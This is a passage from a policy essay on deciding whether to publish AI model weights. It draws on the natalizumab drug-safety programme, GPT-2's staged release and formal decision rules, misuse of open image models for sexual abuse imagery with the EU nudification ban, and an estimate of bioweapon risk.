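Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. The drug stops immune cells from entering inflamed tissue. The FDA approved it in November 2004. In February 2005 the manufacturer withdrew it and the FDA halted its trials because three trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri* reports that two of them died.

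About 4,000 people had taken part in the main trials, and nobody had seen a case of PML before approval. But Jones and Katz, in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, an account from the FDA's neurology division, note that only about 1,100 patients with multiple sclerosis had taken the drug for a year or more. Under the statistical rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections, finding no cases among 1,100 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.7 per 1,000. The two infected patients with multiple sclerosis had taken natalizumab for more than two years, so a trial that ended earlier would probably have missed them.

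Natalizumab's benefit was large. *A randomized, placebo-controlled trial of natalizumab for relapsing multiple sclerosis* (2006) followed 942 patients for two years. Disability worsened in 17% of those on the drug and 29% of those on a placebo. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* reports 0.26 relapses per patient per year on the drug and 0.81 on the placebo. In March 2006 the FDA's advisory committee voted unanimously to return natalizumab to the market. The agency agreed in June and, FDAnews reported, acknowledged that more patients would die.

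Natalizumab returned to the market mainly for patients whom other treatments had not helped or who could not tolerate them, because they had more to gain from it. In the trial, it prevented about 0.54 relapses a year per patient. California Healthline described it as about twice as effective as existing drugs at preventing relapses. If existing drugs prevent half as many, natalizumab adds a benefit of about 0.27 fewer relapses a year for a patient whom those drugs help. For a patient whom they do not help, it adds the full 0.54, provided it works as well in such patients as it did in the trial. Both patients risk PML, but the second gets about twice the added benefit.

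The FDA also restricted how patients could get the drug. Under the TOUCH Prescribing Program, only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres can handle it, and only for registered patients. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* adds that patients have a brain scan before treatment and regular check-ups afterwards. Staff complete a checklist before each infusion. If an answer is worrying, they withhold the infusion until the doctor specifically authorises it. If they do not return a checklist, the manufacturer generally sends no more of the drug for that patient.

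Estimates of the infection rate changed considerably. The early figure was 1 per 1,000 patients, but in 2009 the manufacturer's head of drug safety put it at 0.12 per 1,000, according to Practical Neurology. By November 2017, the rate was 4.19 per 1,000 among 180,656 people treated worldwide, according to Giovannoni's *Incidence of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*. Longer treatment probably explains part of the rise, because TOUCH data showed that the risk grows with time on the drug, especially after two years. The risk is also higher in people who have taken other drugs that suppress the immune system. Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri* (2024) reports that the US rate rose until 2015 and then held steady until 2023, after doctors began using better ways to identify patients at high risk.

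Treating 1,000 patients with natalizumab for two years prevents disability from worsening in about 120. At 4.19 infections per 1,000, that is about 29 patients spared for every infection, so the drug is worthwhile unless one infection is worse than 29 cases of worsening disability. At the early estimate of 1 infection per 1,000, the threshold would have been 120 cases. This rough calculation overstates the benefit because it compares the drug with a placebo, but it also overstates the two-year risk because patients in the 2017 count had taken the drug for about three and a half years on average.

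Jones and Katz ended their account of TOUCH by asking, "Does it really help?" This is hard to answer because every US patient has to join the programme, so there is no outside group for comparison. But the programme gave the FDA counts of both patients and infections, which allowed the agency to find risk factors and change the label. Biogen (2025) still includes the programme and a prominent warning about PML in its prescribing information.

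### How far the comparison holds for model weights

A patient on natalizumab agrees to the risk and also stands to benefit. When a model's weights are published, a hospital may benefit while a fraud victim who never agreed to the risk is harmed. Opioids are a closer parallel, since the FDA counts their effects on people who are not patients. A drug also has a stated use, whereas people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. An assessor would therefore need to make a separate table for each important use and then weigh the tables against one another.

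Trials measure a drug's benefits and harms in the same patients and against a control group. Open release can't be tested this way, because nobody can give a model's weights to a random half of the world and withhold them from the rest. A developer can test how much a model helps people with particular tasks, but the effects of release depend on users it can't observe. Even after trials, natalizumab's worst side effect was discovered only once the drug had been approved, and regulators learned how often it occurred by counting cases for years. Open-weight developers have no such count, because download figures don't show how many people use a model and users have no duty to report what goes wrong.

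The FDA can approve a drug despite some uncertainty partly because it can later require further studies, change the label or take the drug off the market. Natalizumab, for example, left the market about three months after approval. A developer cannot recall published weights, which is a reason to ask for stronger evidence before publishing them than before approving a drug of similar expected harm.

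TOUCH is much closer to structured access. Both limit a product to approved users, set conditions and keep records of what happens. Before deciding on open release, a developer could use such a scheme to measure some benefits that it would otherwise have to guess. The manufacturer of natalizumab can enforce TOUCH's rules by withholding the next dose, because patients need a new infusion every four weeks. A developer that hosts its model can likewise refuse the next request, but it loses this control once it publishes the weights, because users then need nothing more from it.

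## GPT-2: deciding without reliable probabilities

After natalizumab returned to the market, regulators could count infections and estimate their frequency. When OpenAI had to decide in early 2019 whether to publish GPT-2, a model that writes text, it had no comparable data on misuse because few people had had the chance to misuse anything like it. It published the model in four steps over nine months. People who must choose without reliable probabilities can use several decision rules, which can give different answers on the same facts.

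### The staged release

GPT-2 can write whole pages by repeatedly predicting the next word. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, about 1/270 as many as Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, and could do badly on technical subjects.

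On 14 February 2019, OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 and a research paper, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It also expected benefits, such as writing assistants and better translation. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences.

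| Date in 2019 | Version published | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| February | Small | 124 million |
| May | Medium | 355 million |
| August | Large | 774 million |
| November | Full | 1.5 billion |

In May OpenAI also began sharing the two largest versions privately with research partners. It said that before the May release it had considered factors including how easily each version produced coherent text, how soon others might publish a similar model, any evidence of misuse, and the demand for beneficial uses. It gave no probabilities or weights for these factors, so outsiders could not tell how much misuse would have stopped the next step.

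In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reported that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Critics said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce. If the model was nothing special, as the critics said, publishing it would have added little harm, but withholding it would also have sacrificed little benefit.

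### What OpenAI learned by November

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of people in one group found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In November OpenAI published credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the medium version of the model, 6.72 for the large version and 6.91 for the full one. It said the small increase from the large version to the full one made it more inclined to release the full model.

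OpenAI had raised the baseline for that comparison in August by publishing the large version. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the large one, but 0.84 points higher than the medium one. Small additions to risk can therefore accumulate within one staged release, just as they can over a series of models.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. They showed that extremists could do the same, but did not show that any were doing it.

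Detection worked less well than OpenAI had hoped. In August OpenAI thought a useful detector would probably have to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but the one it released in November caught about 95% of the full model's text. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 10,000, and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 written by people, so about five in six flagged posts will be human-written.

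OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no cases of it, and acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models. OpenAI completed its plan anyway, partly to give the field an example of a full staged release.

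### Expected value, maximin and minimax regret

Suppose a developer can release a model at once, release it in stages or withhold it. The developer can score the outcomes but does not know whether the model will be benign or harmful. The scores below are invented and are not estimates for GPT-2.

| | Model proves benign | Model proves harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −300 |
| Staging | 80 | −40 |
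| Withholding | 0 | −10 |

Staging loses 20 points in the benign case because users have to wait. In the harmful case, the developer sees trouble with an early version and stops the release, which limits the loss to 40 points. Withholding still loses 10 points in that case because someone may steal the model or build another like it.

Expected value weights each score by its probability and picks the option with the highest average. If *p* is the chance that the model is harmful, the averages are:

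Release = 100(1 − *p*) − 300*p* = 100 − 400*p*

Staging = 80(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 80 − 120*p*

Withholding = 0(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = −10*p*

Release beats staging when 100 − 400*p* > 80 − 120*p*, which simplifies to 20 > 280*p*, or *p* < 1/14. Staging beats withholding when 80 − 120*p* > −10*p*, or *p* < 8/11. The developer should therefore release if the chance of harm is below about 7%, stage if it is between 7% and 73%, and withhold if it is higher. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 10% and someone who puts it at 70% should both choose staging.

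A developer with no idea of the probability could treat the two cases as equally likely, which would give averages of −100 for release, 20 for staging and −5 for withholding. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) calls this assumption arbitrary, because someone who knows nothing about the probabilities has no reason to think them equal.

Maximin selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it doesn't need probabilities. The worst outcomes here are −300, −40 and −10, so maximin selects withholding. Like a red line, it would do so even if a benign model were worth a million points, because the choice depends only on the worst outcomes.

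The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense only under special conditions, and Sunstein lists three: the chooser can't estimate probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. GPT-2 met the first condition reasonably well. But OpenAI and its users did care about the benefits, and spam and fake news, though harmful, were not disasters on the scale Rawls had in mind. *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, but attractive in some cases, such as when the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable.

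Minimax regret also requires no probabilities, but it accounts for missed benefits. Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score available in the same case. The best scores are 100 if the model is benign and −10 if it is harmful.

| | Regret if benign | Regret if harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 − 100 = 0 | −10 − (−300) = 290 | 290 |
| Staging | 100 − 80 = 20 | −10 − (−40) = 30 | 30 |
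| Withholding | 100 − 0 = 100 | −10 − (−10) = 0 | 100 |

The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is staging. This seems more sensible than maximin here, but the rule has an odd defect, because adding an option it would reject can change which of the other options it picks. Suppose the developer could also withhold the model and pay for an expensive defence programme, which would score −200 if the model is benign and 100 if it is harmful. The best score in the harmful case is now 100, so the largest regret rises to 140 for staging and 110 for withholding alone. The new option's largest regret is 300, so the rule now picks withholding alone instead of staging.

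### The precautionary principle

Many people would say that a developer in doubt should be cautious. Governments have adopted versions of this idea in environmental law as the precautionary principle. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) separates weak versions from strong ones. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, which environmentalists issued in 1998, goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

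Sunstein accepts the weak versions, which he thinks are almost truisms. He objects to a strong version that demands regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Such a rule forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but keeps good drugs from patients who need them. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal instead.

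GPT-2 presents the same difficulty. Publishing the full model might help propagandists, but withholding it would make it harder for outsiders to study how to detect its writing. OpenAI gave help with detection as a reason for the November release. A strong precautionary principle would rule out both choices, even if one is much riskier than the other. In the invented table, withholding loses at most 10 points and release can lose 300. That difference is a good reason for caution, but finding it means comparing the two risks, which the strong principle does not require.

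For the weak version, Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, while stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify legal controls. A staged release can work in much the same way if the developer says in advance what evidence would make it halt the release.

### Robust decision making

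The scores in the table are guesses. Robust decision making, a method developed largely at the US research organisation RAND, tests how much a choice depends on such guesses. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents it as a method for deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely events are or how actions lead to outcomes.

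The participants first set out their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions, and look for the combinations of assumptions that make a plan fail. The participants use these results to improve the plan or choose among alternatives, and repeat the process until they settle on a plan that does acceptably well across many possible futures.

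A water agency in Southern California used the method to check its 25-year plan. The plan did badly in about 120 of 200 simulated futures, mainly when rainfall declined, less rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported supplies more than expected, all at the same time. Keeping the same early steps but reviewing the plan every five years cut the bad outcomes to about 30. Lempert and colleagues report that the agency chose a version with some extra early investment, which cut the bad outcomes to 25.

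In the invented example, staging scores −40 for a harmful model only if the developer always notices the harm in time. If the developer instead notices with probability *c*, and otherwise publishes everything and suffers the full loss of 300, the average score is −40*c* − 300(1 − *c*).

| Chance of noticing in time | Staging's average score if the model is harmful | Chances of harm at which staging has the highest expected value |
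|---|---|---|
| 100% | −40 | 7% to 73% |
| 50% | −170 | 13% to 33% |
| 25% | −235 | 24% to 26% |
| 20% | −248 | None |

People can disagree widely about the chance of harm and still favour staging, as long as they trust the developer to notice trouble. If they think the developer would notice trouble less than about 22% of the time, staging is never the best choice. A real analysis would vary the other scores too.

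Staging can also fail because the weights leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

There is some evidence that robust methods agree with one another more than the rules above do. In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) simulated a town adding pollution to a lake that could suddenly and perhaps irreversibly deteriorate. They tried three robust approaches: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, aiming for acceptable results in many futures, and keeping options open. All three led to similar strategies. Their results suggest that these strategies can be better than the one with the highest expected value when uncertainty is deep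 enough and there are enough options.

### The value of waiting

Keeping options open matters most when an act is irreversible. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to restrict an activity. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) applied a version of this argument to wild land. An owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but cannot restore it after developing it. If the owner will learn more about the land's value in the meantime, preserving it for now has an extra benefit that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

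The extra benefit, before any cost of delay, is:

Value of waiting = (average of the best scores in each case) − (best average score)

Suppose the developer can only release or withhold, and thinks there is a 20% chance the model is harmful. If it never learns more, it should expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 points from releasing and −2 from withholding, so it releases. If it will learn whether the model is harmful before deciding, it releases a benign model and withholds a harmful one, which averages 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 = 78. Waiting therefore gains 78 − 20 = 58 points. If the delay loses 20 points when the model is benign, the gain falls by 0.8 × 20 = 16, to 42.

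Before subtracting the loss from delay, the result can be zero but never negative, because a developer can always ignore what it learns. With these two options, release is better whenever the chance of harm is below 10/39, or about 26%. If research could move the developer's estimate from 20% only as far as 10% or 25%, the developer would release either way, so it would lose 16 points by waiting and gain nothing. Waiting therefore has value only if the developer could learn something in the meantime that would change its decision.

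Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that the original proofs covered all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in proportion to the investment. Economists have disagreed about how far the result extends to other choices, though Narain and colleagues think it holds widely. Publishing a particular set of weights is an all-or-nothing choice, so this dispute matters little here.

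Fisher and Krutilla also assume that the owner can learn about the land without developing it. If learning requires some development, a little may be worthwhile even though it is irreversible. This is the argument for publishing a small model first to see what people do with it. But they warn that such experiments are a poor way to learn about delayed harm. Old refrigerators release gases that damage the ozone layer only after people scrap them, and the resulting skin cancers appear later still. Similarly, a few months without apparent misuse after a small release are little evidence about misuse that takes years to organise.

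### Whether GPT-2's nine months met the test

In the interval, OpenAI's most useful findings about the full model came from partners who had private access to it, so OpenAI could have obtained them without publishing anything. The public releases added evidence about actual use, but this evidence was weaker because OpenAI could easily have missed misuse of the smaller versions, and spammers who found those versions too clumsy might have waited for the full one.

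It is harder to tell whether the findings could have changed the decision. In August OpenAI said that a partner's results or malicious use of the large version might change its plan to publish the full model. The Cornell scores did influence the decision, but they favored the release OpenAI already planned. The detector fell well short of the accuracy OpenAI had thought necessary, and the propaganda study showed a clear way to misuse the model, yet neither finding stopped the release. By then larger models were available elsewhere, so withholding GPT-2 would have prevented less harm than in February.

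The nine-month delay probably met the test, though not by much. OpenAI might have stopped the release if it had found a serious case of misuse in the summer, and waiting sacrificed little benefit because people were already building on the smaller versions. One company had a code-completion tool based on GPT-2 by July. The case for the delay would have been stronger if OpenAI had named in advance the detection rate or level of misuse that would make it stop. The same test applies to shorter delays, such as the Chinese developer Z.ai's later delay of two weeks.

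Staged release also lets the developer decide who studies the model and which findings count as problems. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access for publishing unflattering results, and the developer would be more likely to hear about a problem while it could still withhold the weights.

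## Image generators: harms and benefits with no common measure

OpenAI published GPT-2 with little evidence of how people would misuse it, but there is now plenty of evidence that people misuse open image models. In August 2022 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. People have since used it and later open models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and images of child sexual abuse. Others use the same models for medical research, illustration and advertising. Even if an assessor could count every victim and every useful picture, there would be no obvious common unit for weighing one against the other.

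### Sexual-image abuse in figures

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, publishes some of the best figures on it. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. That was 14% more than in 2024, according to the charity's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If these counts cover the same material, the number of still images fell by about a third. AI-made material is still a small part of what the charity deals with, but its analysts can't see what people make on their own computers and share privately.

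In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports to a removal service about sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that this is more than the 397 reports made in all of 2025, though not every case involved AI.

Counts for adults are less complete. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people, found in posts collected from one board of the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026. About 56% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of site, because a main source for earlier research allowed only celebrity targets. But reports from schools also suggest that ordinary people are at risk. *It Takes a Forum*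 (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) cites nearly 90 schools in 28 countries where, since 2023, students have used AI to make sexual images of classmates.

### How much of the abuse comes from open models

Modified open image models are the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse imagery, according to Casper and colleagues. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that offenders prefer them because they run privately and without moderation. Some offender forums ban members who try to use hosted systems for this purpose, because the company might trace them. Open weights therefore give these offenders a freedom from monitoring that a hosted service would not. This is good evidence of marginal risk, but it doesn't show how much risk one more open model would add to that from models already in circulation.

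Cui and colleagues traced just over 42% of the sexual images of adults to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the sexual videos of adults to Wan, an open video model. These shares rely on an automated detector to estimate the source, and they describe a forum with many technically skilled users. Medeiros and colleagues found that 4chan users shared files for modifying open models, while Reddit users more often promoted commercial apps. Some of those apps may also run on open models, and their customers may not know whose model they are using. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes a supply chain in which tens of developers publish models, thousands of people modify them, and hundreds of applications bring the results to millions of users.

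People also make sexualised images with hosted services. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok, a hosted system from Elon Musk's company xAI, was used to make 3 million in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics tested the models behind popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that seven of the top nine complied with a plain request to undress a person in an AI-generated picture. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. The marginal risk of an open image model is therefore much larger when it is compared with a strictly moderated service than with a loosely moderated one.

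### Research, creative and commercial uses

Researchers quickly built on Stable Diffusion. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) added a way to guide the model with a sketch, a depth map or a figure's pose, which gives illustrators much more control than a written description does. In *RoentGen* (2022), Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on chest X-rays and their radiology reports. Adding the resulting synthetic X-rays to a classifier's real training data improved its performance by about 5%. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million images with Stable Diffusion and found about a hundred near-copies of its training pictures, including photographs of real people. The search exposed a privacy flaw and would have been expensive to run through a paid service.

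A design studio can also privately fine-tune an open model on its own unreleased artwork. Kapoor and colleagues add that researchers can repeat an experiment on the same open model years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models. But a hosted service is enough for many people who want an illustration for an advertisement or a game.

Some benefits come from the same property as the harm. A painter of nudes or a medical illustrator may need a model without a strict nudity filter, and so may someone who wants to make fake nude images of a classmate. A developer who publishes the weights can't make the model work unfiltered for only the painter and the illustrator.

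### Incommensurable and incomparable

Two values are incommensurable if they have no common unit. Better X-ray diagnosis and a teenager's control over images of her own body are plausible examples. Options that involve such values can sometimes still be compared. If a model offered a slight convenience to a few hobbyists and led to thousands of abusive images, withholding it would clearly be better, even without a common unit. Two options are incomparable only if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparison of their value holds.

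In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. He thought reason permits either option in such cases, and the person simply has to choose. Raz also argued that some values partly consist in refusing certain exchanges. Someone who would sell a friendship for enough money doesn't regard it as a friendship. Similarly, a person might think that anyone who asks how many illustrations would make up for a sexual image of a child has misunderstood what is wrong with the image.

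Philosophers often use the small-improvement argument to show that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. Suppose a laboratory can either publish an image model or run it as a filtered service. Publishing it would help more artists and researchers but also lead to more abuse, and after careful thought the laboratory finds neither option better.

1. Publication is not better than the service, and the service is not better than publication.
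2. Publication with a slightly clearer manual for artists is better than publication without one.
3. Publication with the clearer manual is still not better than the service, because a manual is too small a thing to settle the question.
4. If publication and the service were equally good, anything better than publication would also be better than the service.
5. Publication and the service are therefore not equally good, so none of the three usual relations holds between them.

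Critics mostly dispute the first and third steps. One option might be better without the laboratory knowing it, and the laboratory still wouldn't know if the manual were clearer. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang replies with cases where ignorance seems unlikely. Someone can taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, find neither better, and still not think a slightly more fragrant tea would be better than the coffee.

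Chang accepts the argument but denies that such options are incomparable. She thinks they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad painter. Chang imagines a series of painters from that one to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. She argues that one small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. If neither was more creative and they weren't equal, they were on a par.

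John Broome has argued that vagueness explains such cases better. There may be no precise point at which one option becomes better than another, just as no single lost hair makes a man bald in the old puzzle. Chang answers that people can settle a borderline case of baldness arbitrarily, whereas a hard choice between different goods still seems to need a reason.

A developer can compare some options without resolving this dispute. If removing sexual images from the training data reduces abuse without disadvantaging legitimate users, the filtered release is better than the unfiltered one. But the developer could still end up with the worse release through a series of swaps, even if each swap is between two options where neither is better. For example, it might replace the filtered release with a paid service, then replace the service with the unfiltered release.

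### Pricing the harm anyway

One response is to set a price despite the lack of a natural unit. Courts do this when they award damages, and swing weighting produces a rate of exchange between unlike effects. Suppose publishing a model would add benefits worth €20 million a year and 2,000 victims a year, compared with a paid service. The break-even price is:

€20 million ÷ 2,000 = €10,000 per victim

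A developer that publishes its model because of these benefits implicitly values the harm to each victim at less than €10,000.

It is hard to put a price on the harm. A 14-year-old can pay very little to keep fake sexual images of herself off the internet, so the amount she could pay doesn't show how large the harm is. If asked what payment she would accept to allow the images, she might refuse any sum. The harm may also last as long as the images circulate. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a 2017 survey in which nearly 70% of survivors of child abuse imagery constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images.

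Defenders of pricing can answer that awarding damages for a lost leg doesn't imply that the victim would have sold it. Publishing a figure also lets other people challenge an assumption that would otherwise influence the decision unseen. These are good reasons to calculate the break-even price, but they don't fully justify a release, because a court makes the wrongdoer pay the victim, while a developer can put a price on the harm without compensating anyone.

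### Rights that benefits cannot offset

The Internet Watch Foundation calls every item of abuse imagery a violation of a child's basic rights to safety, dignity and childhood. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated rights as limits on how people may pursue their goals, however valuable the goals are. If he is right, no number of illustrators who benefit can make up for the harm to one victim, because none of them was entitled to benefit from violating her rights.

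But the developer of a general model only makes it easier for the person who makes the image to violate the right. A ban on everything that makes a violation more likely would also prohibit selling cameras and photo-editing software. Limits on image models also restrict other rights, such as freedom of expression.

A believer in rights can reply that rights impose duties on suppliers as well as abusers. A supplier must not design a tool for abuse, and must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable abuse of a general-purpose one. This view doesn't require banning cameras, but deciding which precautions are reasonable requires some weighing. The developer has to ask whether cleaning the training data protects enough people to justify the work and any loss of quality. The developer still must not treat the artists' enjoyment as compensation for the victims' suffering.

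### Comparing cases without a total

A third approach is to compare particular releases and give reasons for each decision, much as the FDA's reviewers do with drugs. An assessor might approve a model that draws landscapes well but people badly, and reject one whose maker tuned it to undress people in photographs. The assessor would then decide which of the two a new model resembles more, and in many cases that would be easy.

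Without a total, though, assessors may reach the verdict they wanted, especially about their own releases, and may treat similar models differently. Precedent can help, because an assessor that has already approved one model and must publish its reasons has to point to a relevant difference before rejecting the next.

The comparison also has to rest on tests rather than on a model's description. *Open Models, Open Risks* (Han et al., 2026) measured unsafe output across open image models and found some that seemed harmless until they were tested systematically. Given such tests, case-by-case comparison is probably the most workable of the three approaches for general models. The break-even price would then serve as a check, and rights would limit what counts as a benefit.

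### The EU ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps use AI to produce fake nude images of real people. An EU ban on them began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban is part of a set of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers AI systems that generate child abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.

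A company may not put such a system on the market if its intended purpose is to generate this material. The ban also covers a general system if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical modification. Users break the ban only if they use a system to make the material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

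The legislature's stated reasons are mostly about rights. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* describes non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence and abuse, and says the ban protects dignity, autonomy and privacy. It accepts that the ban restricts freedom of expression and business, but defends the restriction as proportionate. Consensual and medical uses remain lawful, as do artistic nudes that don't realistically depict an identifiable person. A company therefore can't defend a nudification app by pointing to its profits or its users' enjoyment. For general systems, the test is whether the safeguards were reasonable, which leaves room for case-by-case judgment.

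NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day after its ban on AI nudification took effect, though that is too early to judge enforcement. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Britain has created its own offences, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on them.

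### Whether the ban settles the release of a general model

The ban settles the comparison for models built only for nudification. An assessor shouldn't count an abuser's satisfaction as a benefit, so these models have no benefit to weigh against their harm. A general model also has lawful uses. The recitals say that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. They also say that what a provider must do about reported misuse depends on how it released the system, and give open-source releases as an example.

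Critics disagree about whether the ban goes too far or not far enough. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written before the final text, warned that the ban could restrict open-source AI too much and argued that providers who take proper precautions should not be liable for other people's misuse. Stan reports the opposite complaint, that a ban on apps misses the open tools on Hugging Face. But the final text is not limited to apps. A hosted tool that undresses people on a plain request and has no moderation appears to fail its test. AI Forensics found evidence of output moderation in only 3% of the tools it audited.

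The ban is harder to apply to downloadable weights. It covers AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component of a system, so weights published without an interface may fall outside it. If the ban does cover them, compliance depends largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification". People often adapt image models by adding a small file that someone else has trained, which takes little skill but can greatly change what the model produces. If regulators call this a significant modification, a developer could comply by cleaning its training data, even if it can foresee that others will undo the work. If they don't, few open image models that depict people well would comply, because the developer can't stop anyone from adding such a file.

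Even with a clear legal answer, a developer would not know how much abuse a release adds, because that depends partly on whether people obey the law. Medeiros and colleagues studied forum posts from the second half of 2025, before the EU ban, and found that many members knew about existing laws but were unconcerned. Pressure on hosting sites looks more promising. The same study points to Civitai, a large repository of modified image models, whose policy on the likenesses of real people shows that a host can act effectively, though not against copies people have already downloaded.

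## Bioweapon assistance: an attempt to put the balance in money

Deaths from biological weapons can be priced, unlike image abuse, because governments have a standard price for preventing a death. But image abuse has many known victims, while no AI-assisted pandemic has happened, so there are no deaths to count. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated the deaths and the monetary cost that would result from publishing models that could help amateurs make such weapons. The cost was higher than any economic benefit he thought likely. He still concluded that publication might do more good than harm, because it could reduce a different, larger risk.

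### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, and it was mainly worried about biological weapons. Opus 4 is a hosted model, but Greenblatt asked what would happen if developers published the weights of models with that ability.

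Greenblatt expected publishing such models to cause about 100,000 more deaths a year than in a world where nobody publishes them and closed models have good safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Most of that estimate comes from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. A reader of the post compared it with the toll of past epidemics, which killed an average of 0.0287% of humanity a year between 1900 and 2023. At the 2025 population, that rate would mean 2.36 million deaths a year, so Greenblatt's figure would raise the toll by about 4%.

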